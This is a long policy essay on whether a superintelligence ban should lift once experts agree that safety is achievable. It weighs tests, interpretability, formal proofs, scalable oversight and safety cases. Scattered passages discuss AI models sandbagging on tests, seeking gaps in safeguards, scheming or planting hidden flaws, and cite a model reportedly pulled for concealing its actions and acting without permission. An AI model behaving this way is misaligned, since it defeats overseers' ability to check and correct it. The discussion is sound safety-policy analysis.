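Yudkowsky says "impossible" can mean either that a mathematical proof from stated assumptions rules something out, or "I can't see any way to do that", which is how he says he has always used the word. He also points out that calling safe superintelligence impossible in principle is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, so a single working design would refute it. People who declared powered flight impossible were making the same kind of claim.

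Yudkowsky's best-known warning is consistent with this. He and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would cause human extinction. The passage that Scher and colleagues quote limits this claim to systems built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and on something like the present understanding of AI. Yudkowsky has also said that with 200 years to work on the problem, and no penalty for failed attempts, he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances of solving it. Someone with this view can fully support the consensus condition, because the ban would allow the time needed to solve the problem.

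Other campaigners' claims are narrower than they first sound. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, wrote in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026 that governments should prohibit superintelligence because there is "no technical solution in sight" for keeping control. This supports a ban now, but it doesn't explain why ControlAI's bill has no provision for lifting one. A separate worry of Miotti's explains the omission better. Even if a brilliant scientist found a solution, he says, only government action would stop another company or country from going ahead without it.

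Aguirre also does not claim that control is impossible in principle. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 newsletter reported his conclusion with the qualifier "on the current development path". In the paper, he accepts that a route to control might exist in theory, through formally verified systems whose abilities grow gradually, but says it would require a "near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices". Without this concession, it would be hard to defend the exit clause in his own institute's Statement as a sincere description of an unlikely but genuine way out.

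That leaves Yampolskiy as the main defender of the claim that would make the condition impossible to meet, but he rules out only complete safety for the most difficult kind of system. If "safely" means a very low risk, as many of the Statement's supporters want, his conclusion doesn't show that the condition can never be met.

### Whether to remove the exit

People who want a permanent ban can argue that control is so unlikely that any certificate would probably be a mistake, without having to prove that control is impossible. Suppose, as before, that a real solution would win broad agreement 80% of the time. The table shows how likely a solution that experts have agreed on is to be real, depending on how plausible it was beforehand and how often false solutions win agreement.

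| Chance beforehand that the solution is real | If 5% of false solutions win agreement | If 0.1% of false solutions win agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 14% | 89% |

For someone who starts at 1%, an ordinary consensus would be wrong about six times out of seven, and lifting the ban on that basis would lead to disaster more often than not. This is the best argument for removing the exit from the ban. However, someone who starts at 1% should also want experts to test proposed solutions much more severely, and the right-hand column shows how much that could achieve. Removing the exit makes sense only if no realistic test could be severe enough, or if politicians would be sure to weaken it.

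A later parliament could repeal even a permanent ban, so omitting the conditions for lifting it would only let that parliament do so without meeting any standard. Supporters of a permanent ban might regret this if public opinion changed.

### If experts agreed that control is impossible

There is nothing close to a consensus today that superintelligence is impossible to control. When Yampolskiy reviewed the question in 2020, he found no academic publication devoted to whether the control problem is solvable, and complained that neither optimists nor pessimists had offered rigorous arguments. One optimist, Baumann, put the chance of successful alignment at about 80%, but by that he meant only that AI systems would follow their operators' goals. Russell, who later signed the Statement, thought that solving the safety problem well enough to move forward was feasible but not easy.

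If experts came to agree that no superintelligence could be certified as controllable, the Statement's ban would stay in place, as it would if they remained divided, but other decisions would change. Governments could stop funding research into controlling superintelligence and spend the money on narrower systems. They could also tell the public that the ban was permanent. A licence that requires a company to "guarantee" control, which Aguirre has called for, would in effect be a ban, since no company could qualify for it.

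The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggests that a proof of impossibility would help countries and companies coordinate, because nobody wants to build an unaligned AI. But companies that had promised investors a superintelligence would have a strong reason to look for flaws in the proof.

Governments would also have to read the finding carefully, because a theorem applies only to systems that fit its assumptions. Experts might agree that nobody can control an autonomous system that rewrites itself, but still disagree about a system that cannot change its own code or act without permission. A legislature could then make the ban permanent for the first kind and keep the consensus condition for the second. Even for the first kind, it should let researchers present a design that they think escapes the proof, since one such design would disprove a claim of impossibility.

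Even if experts one day certified a superintelligence as controllable, governments could probably lift the ban only for that system. Yampolskiy reproduces an argument in which an attacker extracts the code of an AI program that has been proved safe, removes its safety features and distributes the altered copy. The original proof remains valid, but it doesn't cover the copy.

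## The case against making consensus the test

Someone can believe that researchers will eventually learn to control a superintelligence and still think that scientific consensus is the wrong thing to wait for. Dean Ball has made the best-known version of this case. He attacks the phrase "until proven safe", which does not appear in the Statement, though others also read it that way. The AI Safety Newsletter, which the Center for AI Safety publishes, described the institute's poll as showing support for holding off until superintelligence is "proven safe and controllable". Proof would be a stricter test than broad agreement, but most of Ball's objections apply to both.

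### Learning without building

In a debate hosted by Shapira, Ball told Tegmark that nobody can determine by speculation whether a superintelligence is safe. He said researchers have to build it, or at least large parts of it, and study it in a confined setting. In his example, the government allows GPT-6 but decides that GPT-7 is too frightening. Work on GPT-7 then stops, including the work that would have shown whether the fear was justified, so the ban prevents scientists from producing the evidence they are waiting for.

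The problem is real if "development" covers experiments, as it does on a plain reading. Mowshowitz reads the Statement more narrowly, as forbidding only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He adds that its loudest opponents don't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own account a reasonable version of the ban would stop very little for now. This is a good answer for the early years of a ban. Later, though, the most informative experiments would probably involve systems just short of the forbidden kind, and the experts' verdict would depend on how much they could learn about superintelligence from those systems.

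Tegmark's examples suggest a solution. A reactor company calculates the risk of a meltdown before it gets permission to build, and laboratories study dangerous viruses in special facilities, with advance approval. AI lacks a theory good enough for a calculation like the reactor company's. The virus laboratories are a better model, because research continues in a few supervised places. But the Statement makes no exception for supervised experiments, so a legislature would have to write one.

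The American bill suggests that legislators may not be so careful. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason in November 2026, points out that it would bar anyone from developing, possessing or funding a system with even one listed "precursor" trait, such as the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors had claimed in their press release that today's models can already "automate research to build smarter AI". On Schlangen's reading, the bill would outlaw systems that companies use now, and alignment researchers would presumably lose them too. The bill has no consensus clause, so it is evidence only of how politicians write bans, not of how they should end them.

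### Who would hold the power

If only one licensed group may run the dangerous experiments, that group has a monopoly. Ball described it as perhaps "a global governmental cartel". In an exchange on X after the Statement's launch, he argued that an enforceable ban would need a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. He worries less about losing to China than about a small ruling group that controls a decisive tool of violence, with a privileged middle class beneath it and a large underclass that has little say over its own life. He thinks licensing would make this outcome substantially more likely.

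The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can declare a goal before they know how to enforce it, and asked why even the arrangement Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Ball accepted that Alexander's comparison with abolishing slavery made some sense. Tegmark compared the Statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters rightly demanded a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a child-labour law is far easier to implement. Ball has a point, since an inspector can see a child in a factory but cannot learn a model's capabilities by walking round a data centre.

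Tegmark later said the vagueness was deliberate, because public agreement on a principle gives experts a reason to work out the details. Kokotajlo, who signed because he thought the Statement was common sense, said it was not a detailed policy proposal. This is a fair defence of a petition, but it would not help a legislature that copied the clause into law.

Mowshowitz complained that Ball left only a choice between building superintelligence as soon as possible and accepting an all-powerful world body. Another participant in the exchange observed that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is also meant to avoid centralising power, by giving council members a veto over its technical chief. Its inspections would still be intrusive, but the inspectors would answer to governments.

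The fear that a ban would give its enforcers unchecked power is mostly a reason to oppose bans in general, because inspectors would need the same authority whatever condition ended the ban. But the consensus condition adds one danger. If a single licensed project produced nearly all the evidence, its staff could hasten or delay agreement by choosing what to publish. They would have much less influence over a ban that ended on a fixed date.

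### Technologies that nobody proved safe

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the Statement's two conditions. A writer replying to Miotti in Persuasion makes a similar point, arguing that governments handled railways, aviation, nuclear energy and recombinant DNA most successfully when they combined mandatory standards with procedures that kept costs down for developers. Recombinant DNA fits his argument poorly, though, because the scientists involved stopped work until they broadly agreed on how to continue. Something like a consensus test has therefore worked at least once, although for a much smaller field.

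Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more developed argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, six months before the Statement. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly and are cautious about using new tools where mistakes are dangerous. Gradual use exposes failures while people can still fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that safety depends on where and how people use a system, not only on the model. If so, even the best panel would struggle to certify in advance that superintelligence "will be done safely". They want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from failures, rather than try to stop the technology from spreading.

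Ball also thinks standards should develop from experience, but his argument doesn't depend on superintelligence being far away. In an interview with Wiblin, he said that some form of it is very likely within 20 years, and that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive".

Learning from use works when failures are small, visible and reversible. Tegmark objects that losing control of a superintelligence would be none of these. Ball replied that people who try to imagine risks in advance tend to overstate them, because they picture a society that does nothing in response. He said that anyone shown today's AI tools five years earlier would have predicted ruined elections and no software engineers. His reply is persuasive about jobs and misinformation, where harm builds up gradually and institutions have time to respond, but less so about loss of control, because a system that had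 escaped its overseers could work against their attempts to adapt.

If progress is as gradual as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a ban that covered only superintelligence would interfere with very little for a long time, which also weakens the practical case against such a ban. Their argument has more force against a ban defined broadly enough to cover ordinary systems, which Schlangen and Ball both expect lawmakers to write.

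### Agreement and risk

A government deciding whether to end a ban needs to know how great the danger is, and a count of experts who call a project safe is a poor measure of it. Suppose two experts both put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%. One calls this safe because new medicines would save so many lives, and the other does not. They would count as disagreeing, although they agree on the facts and differ only on the political question of how much danger to accept.

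People can also interpret "safely" differently, and so withhold agreement for very different reasons. Ball imagined a regulator staffed by union representatives and other interested parties who blocked a useful GPT-7 because it might displace workers. If the Supreme Court had to decide only whether the same model would take over the world, he expected all nine justices to say no. Tegmark agreed that the Statement's supporters had a range of fears. Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, worried most about losing control. Others feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders worried about human dignity.

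If scientists were divided in the same way, those worried about unemployment could keep the ban in place after others had solved the control problem. DebateUS's guide *Debating Superintelligence* concludes that neither of the Statement's conditions can be cleanly met, so the ban would in effect be permanent unless someone persuaded the public to lift it anyway. The definition of "broad" determines how small a minority could keep the ban in place. A government could reduce the problem by asking the experts only about loss of control and leaving jobs and dignity to elected politicians.

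### A threshold or a regulator

A risk threshold would separate the scientific question from the political one, because a legislature would set the number and experts would estimate whether a project fell below it. Tegmark's model is nuclear power, where, as he described it, a company must show that the risk of a meltdown is less than one in 10,000 years. With about 400 reactors running worldwide, a meltdown would happen about once every 25 years if each only just met that limit. A country can recover from a meltdown, but the same annual risk of human extinction would add up to about 1% over a century. A legislature would therefore need a far lower number and would have to decide whether it applied to each year, each system or the whole technology.

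Even a well-chosen threshold doesn't remove the need for experts to agree. Reactor engineers can estimate risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data on superintelligence. Ball and Tegmark, for example, gave figures of roughly 0.01% and 90%, though for somewhat different events. The ordinary average of those figures is about 45%, while their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1%. Under a 2% limit, the project would fail by the first method and pass by the second. A threshold gives experts a better question to answer, but it still needs a rule for what happens when their answers are far apart.

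People on both sides of the argument support approval by a regulator. Tegmark wants an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Miotti's critic in Persuasion wants independent experts to test and approve the more powerful systems. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, wants an AI agency but rejects the American bill's permanent, unilateral ban. However, Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment.

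The history of thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, shows why it matters that a regulator can act when scientists disagree. Tegmark cited the drug in the debate but wrongly said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The worldwide total was probably nearer 10,000, and very few were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the drug until the company supplied better evidence. She did not need a consensus that the drug was dangerous, because the company had to satisfy her that it was safe and could not do so.

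Ball doubts that this would work for a technology as general as AI. He thinks a regulator would be either too narrow to matter or so broad that threatened industries could use it to block competition. He also argues that regulators lock in the assumptions of their time. In his view, the FDA's large trials suit diseases that behave alike in everyone, but not cancers that need a different treatment for each patient. A consensus test has an advantage here because scientists can change their minds about what counts as good evidence without waiting for a new statute.

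### A fixed term and a deferred exit

A government could also choose an end date, or pass the restrictions now and decide later how they should end. Finke (2026) recommends combining the two in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July workshop paper. He assumes that the NATO states and China agree to cap the computing power used to train AI, while some weaker states stay out. He also assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips, so governments would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

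Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found that none specifies criteria for ending the treaty entirely. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a single state that wants to leave before the goal has been met. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause on "extraordinary events", and other governments still dispute North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some treaties have end dates, such as START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had a 15-year term that could be extended by five years.

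By this standard, the Statement's clause has no precedent. This is only weak evidence against the clause. The states that banned biological weapons did not expect germ warfare to become safe, so they had no reason to specify when the ban should end. Supporters of the Statement need to specify this because they hope superintelligence will become safe.

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria:

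- Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the risks have really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents try to keep the ban in place.
- Verifiability is how easily everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
- Preservation of sovereignty is how free each government remains to change its mind.
- Precedent is how well the condition has worked in earlier treaties.

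He gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. In ranking them this way, he assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The grades are his own qualitative judgements.

| Condition, as graded by Finke | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
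| No stated condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Deferral to a later specification | N/A | High | N/A | Medium |

Finke doesn't rate expert consensus separately. He treats it as one way of judging progress in preparedness, a category that also covers technical milestones such as provable guarantees. The category's "high" rating for accuracy therefore doesn't show that consensus would be accurate, and he admits that how best to measure preparedness is an open problem.

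He is wary of giving a council of experts the power to end the treaty. Governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council, or be more or less cautious overall. They would see its verdict as a limit on their sovereignty and be less likely to sign. (As printed, his example has the council ending the treaty if the treaty was substantially reducing the risk, which must be a slip.) He suggests that the council could instead judge solutions to specific problems chosen in advance, like the lists of prize problems mathematicians have published.

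A fixed term is easy to verify, but Finke warns that developers who expected no renewal could spend the last months preparing to expand, and that lobbyists would know exactly when to press governments.

Finke's precedent for deferral is the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed governments to research on the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later. Because AI advances much faster than ozone depletion, he would impose the restrictions first and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them.

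Under Finke's proposal, the treaty would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If governments had not agreed on the conditions by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took roughly that long, and signatories would need time to stay ahead of an outsider that suddenly acquired enough chips. If there were no such outsiders, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

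Finke's proposal has an advantage over the Statement, since negotiators would not have to decide today what evidence should count. But it reverses the burden of proof, because disagreement would end the ban after seven years at most, whereas under the Statement disagreement keeps the ban in place. A government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and wait, or claim extraordinary events and leave in four months. Negotiators could prevent the first tactic by keeping the restrictions in force until governments agreed on conditions, though fewer states might then sign.

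Finke still expects to need some scientific agreement. He thinks the new organisation might become unnecessary if experts came to agree on what preparation would be adequate. He suggests surveying specialists in the United States and China now, although he expects contradictory answers and no clear majority. Experts should find it easier to agree on the tests than to agree that a system has passed them, especially if they choose the tests before any company has a superintelligence to sell.

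## Whether safety could be shown before a superintelligence exists

Even if experts agreed on the tests, they would have no superintelligence to run them on. Engineers also have to judge a new bridge before it exists, and they usually get it right, though they did not always. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) reports that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark are among the paper's 17 authors, so it is a good guide to the evidence that some of the Statement's best-known supporters would want.

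Without such a theory for AI, scientists would have to study weaker systems and argue that their findings also hold for a much stronger one. Several kinds of evidence could support that argument, but each has a different weakness.

### Three million clean trials

Developers rely mostly on tests. They run a model on many tasks and ask people to try to provoke it into misbehaving, a practice called red-teaming. Enough tests could show, at a chosen level of confidence, that a system fails less often than some stated rate. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

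| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rate they rule out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | Above 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | Above 1 in a billion |

If testers see one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so they would need about 4.7 million trials to support the claim of one in a million.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver. They conclude that its failure rate is "probably" less than one in a million miles. The "probably" is justified, because by the same formula that record gives only about 63% confidence in the limit.

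A limit of one failure in a million may also be far too high. A system that handled a billion tasks a day could fail 1,000 times a day and stay within it. If each failure meant losing control, and a government wanted the total risk over a billion tasks to stay below 0.01%, the failure rate would have to be below one in ten trillion. Testers would need about 30 trillion trials without a failure to show that.

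The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Dalrymple and colleagues note that drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they got used to them, and the million miles would then be weaker evidence of safety. A superintelligence would change its surroundings far more. Suppose that one test task in 10,000 gives a system an opportunity to seize power. Three million clean trials would include only about 300 such opportunities, enough to show only that the system's chance of taking one is at most about 1%. If one task in ten offered an opportunity after release, the system could fail once in every 1,000 tasks, even though the tests had suggested a failure rate of at most one in a million.

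Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's 2024 *safety cases* sketches describe a hypothetical future model whose developers cannot rule out that it can deliberately underperform.

Safety is harder to show when opponents search for the rare input that fails. Finke describes a 2025 trial in which motivated testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected model. Many got some of these answers, but nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A superintelligence might look for gaps in its own safeguards, and it would be better at finding them than any tester.

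Ordinary use provides many more trials than any laboratory can. Finke considers requiring an absence of AI-related incidents before limits are relaxed, but calls this only weak evidence of safety. In one database he cites, 211 of the 370 incidents counted in 2025 involved malicious actors, so an opponent of lifting a ban could cause incidents on purpose. Incidents during a ban would involve only the weaker systems that the ban permits.

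Safety results for one model may not hold for the next, even when the step between them is small. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the newer model had done worse on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI could detect these problems because it had a finished model to test, and good results for GPT-6 Astra would not have revealed them.

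### Looking inside the network

Understanding how a system works can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to support a safety claim. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 attempts, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million attempts. Testers can support the failure rate of each safeguard with about 3,000 trials without a failure, so about 6,000 trials can replace roughly three million trials of the two together.

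Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 attempts would fail together once in a million only if their failures were independent. If the second also failed in one in ten of the cases where the first did, both would fail together once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred times more often. Safeguards trained on similar data could easily share weaknesses, and a clever system would look for them.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a similar analysis might work inside a single network, with the help of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. If it did, interpretability researchers might be able to show that a model has no plan to deceive them, whereas testers can report only that it has never tried.

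The most common approach, as Finke describes it, is to list a network's "features", the distinct concepts it computes with. If the list were complete and explained the network's outputs, researchers could predict the network's behavior in untested situations. Finke found no agreed, precise version of this idea that could serve as a condition in a treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that researchers can sometimes find features and activate them, but say the deeper workings remain opaque.

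Stronger models may also be harder to interpret. In late November 2026, OpenAI said that models had become harder to monitor as their capabilities grew, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). This is a bad sign for efforts to explain a model's whole network, which is harder than monitoring what the model does.

Even if researchers could explain 99% of a large model's behaviour, the remaining 1% could include what the model does when it has a chance to escape, since such chances are rare. A full account of one model might also be incomplete for its successor, and a superintelligence could use concepts that people do not have. The evidence would be much stronger if researchers could show that their methods kept working, without redesign, on each larger model. They would still have to assume that the methods would work on models larger than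 any they had examined.

### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues prefer evidence that does not depend on observing the system in every situation. They propose "guaranteed safe" AI, which needs three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
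- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, to show that the system meets the specification in the modelled world.

Formal proof is the only candidate method that could, in principle, show that a system much smarter than the people who approved it is safe. A chess beginner can check that a grandmaster's move is legal, and a verifier can likewise check a plan without being able to invent it. Theorems showing that no method can correctly judge every program do not rule this out, because a verifier may reject any plan it can't prove safe.

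Researchers have made progress on the components, but mostly in limited settings. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a 2025 survey of research aims, lists several approaches, including turning what a neural network has learned into ordinary code that people can verify. It illustrates the limits of this approach with the example of a physicist, who can usually program the steering of a rocket but cannot write down how they recognise their own mother. A system verified this way would therefore lack some of the original network's abilities, and might not be a superintelligence.

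*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites work in which systems learned world models with a measurable error, and other work in which systems improved their behaviour with a formal guarantee. It presents combining learning with verification as a vision for the next generation of AI agents, so a finished method is unlikely soon. Finke says many people in AI development treat provably safe systems as out of reach.

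A proof of safety is only as reliable as the world model it uses. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect of the system that matters for safety, and to err on the side of caution where possible. That seems achievable for a machine that doses insulin, but much harder for a superintelligence, which would be valuable largely because it found things nobody had thought to model. A very cautious world model would treat every unfamiliar plan as dangerous, and the verifier would then block the discoveries people wanted. Dalrymple and colleagues also admit that harm is hard to define formally, which makes the specification difficult for much the same reason as the judge that Melo and colleagues proposed. They say society should ideally set the acceptable level of risk, as it would with a risk threshold.

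Guarantees for parts of a system are more realistic. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions guarantees that cover only some modules, so people would have to control less of the system themselves. For example, engineers might prove that the chips running a model always stop when they receive a signed shutdown command. Such a proof would be direct evidence of controllability, and it would hold however clever the model was, if the engineers had described the chips correctly. But it would not show whether the model could talk its operators out of sending the command.

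### Weaker overseers

Most proposals for controlling a superintelligence need a weaker party to supervise a stronger one. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and they can study it now by having small models supervise larger ones. The paper *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several methods for scalable oversight, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge. In related experiments, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and test whether it outperforms the weaker one. The weak model stands in for people supervising a system smarter than they are.

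These experiments try to measure the gap in ability between overseer and AI that makes superintelligence dangerous. If oversight worked equally well however wide the gap became, experts could reasonably argue that it would also work on a superintelligence. The results so far suggest that it works less well as the gap widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats oversight as a game between players of unequal ability and measures the gap in Elo points, the units of chess ratings. A chess player 400 points ahead should score about ten points for every one that the opponent scores.

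Engels then calculated the chance of success if trusted models supervised a stronger model, which became trusted and supervised the next. Across a gap of 400 points, the chance was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about spotting secret traitors), 10.0% in a game about backdoors in computer code and 9.4% in a wargame. The chances fell further for stronger systems.

These figures come from four games and a theoretical model, so they can't be taken as the odds for a real superintelligence. Better methods might also raise them. But even the best is about 50%, far below what an expert could call safe.

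The model also shows where extrapolation could go wrong. In it, a player's skill at the game rises with general intelligence until the player has mastered the task, then levels off. If skill at deceiving an overseer also levelled off, a superintelligence might be no better at it than a system somewhat above human level, and oversight might still work. Researchers cannot learn from weak systems whether this skill levels off, or whether a stronger system will discover a kind of deception that no weaker one could attempt.

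A ban could hinder this research. *Confirmation bias* notes that if a weaker system can accurately judge a stronger one, its feedback could improve the stronger one. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty restricts research that advances towards superintelligence, so inspectors would have to decide whether an experiment on oversight was safety research, capability research or both.

### Handing the research to AI systems

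AI companies have also considered letting AI systems do the alignment research. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues call this the "de facto plan" of some developers and find it questionable unless it also gives human decision-makers the understanding they need.

How much AI-written research could prove depends on how people check it. If an AI system writes a proof that a simple program can verify, nobody has to trust the system. If it designs an experiment, other laboratories can repeat it. But much alignment research consists of judgements about what an experiment means or which dangers deserve attention, which are difficult to check without redoing the reasoning. A system with its own goals would also have an interest in which control methods people adopted.

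The volume of AI-written research adds to the difficulty. Suppose that AI systems write 10,000 papers on control, and people check 200 of them at random without finding a flaw. By the 3/n rule, up to 1.5% of the papers, or 150, could still be wrong. A larger sample would help if the flaws were accidental, but it might not help at all if a deceptive system had put them there, because the system would have chosen flaws that checkers tend to miss.

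The argument for relying on AI researchers is therefore strongest while they are weak enough for people to follow their work. They might build the tools for checking slightly stronger ones, much as in Engels's chain of overseers, but the same question arises about each link. OpenAI seems to accept that the chain needs a limit. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company wrote in September 2026 that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without people, "unless and until it can be done safely". This condition is close to the Statement's, which concerns whether development will be done safely rather than whether it can be.

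### Putting the evidence into a safety case

No single kind of evidence looks sufficient, so experts would need a way to combine several. Engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For example, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes between giving customers access to a model through the developer's own servers and publishing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A safety case for the first would not cover the second, because anyone with the weights could remove the safeguards.

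Barrett and colleagues use a version of the method called Assurance 2.0. A case of this kind has four main parts:

- The claim states what is safe, in which setting and to what degree.
- The argument divides the claim into smaller ones and explains why they are enough to establish it.
- The evidence supports the smallest claims, usually with tests, measurements or proofs.
- Defeaters are reasons why a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it, and the case has to answer them or admit the remaining risk.

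They tried it on a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of their code. They considered the danger of scheming, in which the agent secretly works against the company. One claim in their case concerns taking down the agent's work if something goes wrong. They raised three challenges to this claim, all about timing. Time passes between detecting a problem and responding to it, the agent may become more capable while the claim is supposed to hold, and some of its code may already be inside robots that customers have bought. Someone who only asked whether the agent was safe could easily overlook the third challenge.

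Barrett and colleagues also ask whether the case's simplifications are "true enough", and whether it agrees well enough with outside knowledge and explains any disagreement. They say the decision-maker should be able to explain the case, reason from it, make predictions with it, challenge it and revise it, and should list what they don't understand. They have designed tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone. They think such tests matter because companies work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write their safety documents, so a polished case no longer proves that anyone understands it.

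For the consensus condition, a safety case would give experts something much better to agree on than whether superintelligence will be safe. They could, for example, accept the evidence on oversight but reject the claim that it holds for stronger systems. In their second trial, Barrett and colleagues applied their method to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that superintelligence would kill everyone, where uncertainty is far greater than at RobotCorp. They found that direct measurements of the system can connect an argument to fact when uncertainty is low, but that the connection may have to come from structural and theoretical arguments when uncertainty is very high. A safety case for a superintelligence that nobody had built would face that very high uncertainty, and it would depend mostly on the claim that findings from weaker systems carry over.

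Safety cases for real models are recent. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, described one in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. His team listed nine ways a misaligned model might cause serious harm and wrote a couple of pages on each, explaining why the risk was low. They had already written detailed cases for hypothetical future models, but he said working with a real deployment revealed many important constraints. This somewhat supports Ball's view that people learn about safety by building things, although the model was much weaker than a superintelligence.

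OpenAI has proposed requiring structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". The company says it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

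The proposed documents would cover how training avoids rewarding bad behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the internal checks. A member of another team would write a dissenting report looking for weaknesses in the case, and the training team would have to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could stop the run. The company would also need a plan for pausing every affected run if a new finding, such as a security flaw, undermined the case.

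The dissenting report is a sensible way to look for reasons a safety case might fail, but everyone with a veto would work for the company. Mowshowitz doubted that the proposal would be enough, though he thought that carrying it out fully would put the industry far ahead of where it was. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. A safety case for a training run doesn't show that the finished model is safe.

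### Certifying a method or a machine

Aviation regulators approve aircraft designs and individual aircraft separately. A manufacturer gets a type certificate by showing, through calculations and tests, that a design meets the safety rules. Each aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate before it can fly. The regulator issues one if the aircraft matches the approved design and is in a safe condition. Major changes to the design need a new approval.

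Scientists could similarly certify either a method for building superintelligence or one particular superintelligence. Before any superintelligence exists, they could certify only the method, and the comparison with aircraft shows that such a certificate would cover little.

| What happens after the certificate | In aviation | With an AI method |
|---|---|---|
| Someone scales the design up | The larger version needs its own approval | The larger model may have abilities that nobody tested |
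| Someone else alters it | The person making a major change needs approval for it | Further training by another developer may weaken or remove the safeguards |
| Someone careless builds it | Inspectors compare the aircraft with the approved design | Inspectors can check the training records, but have no design for the finished network |

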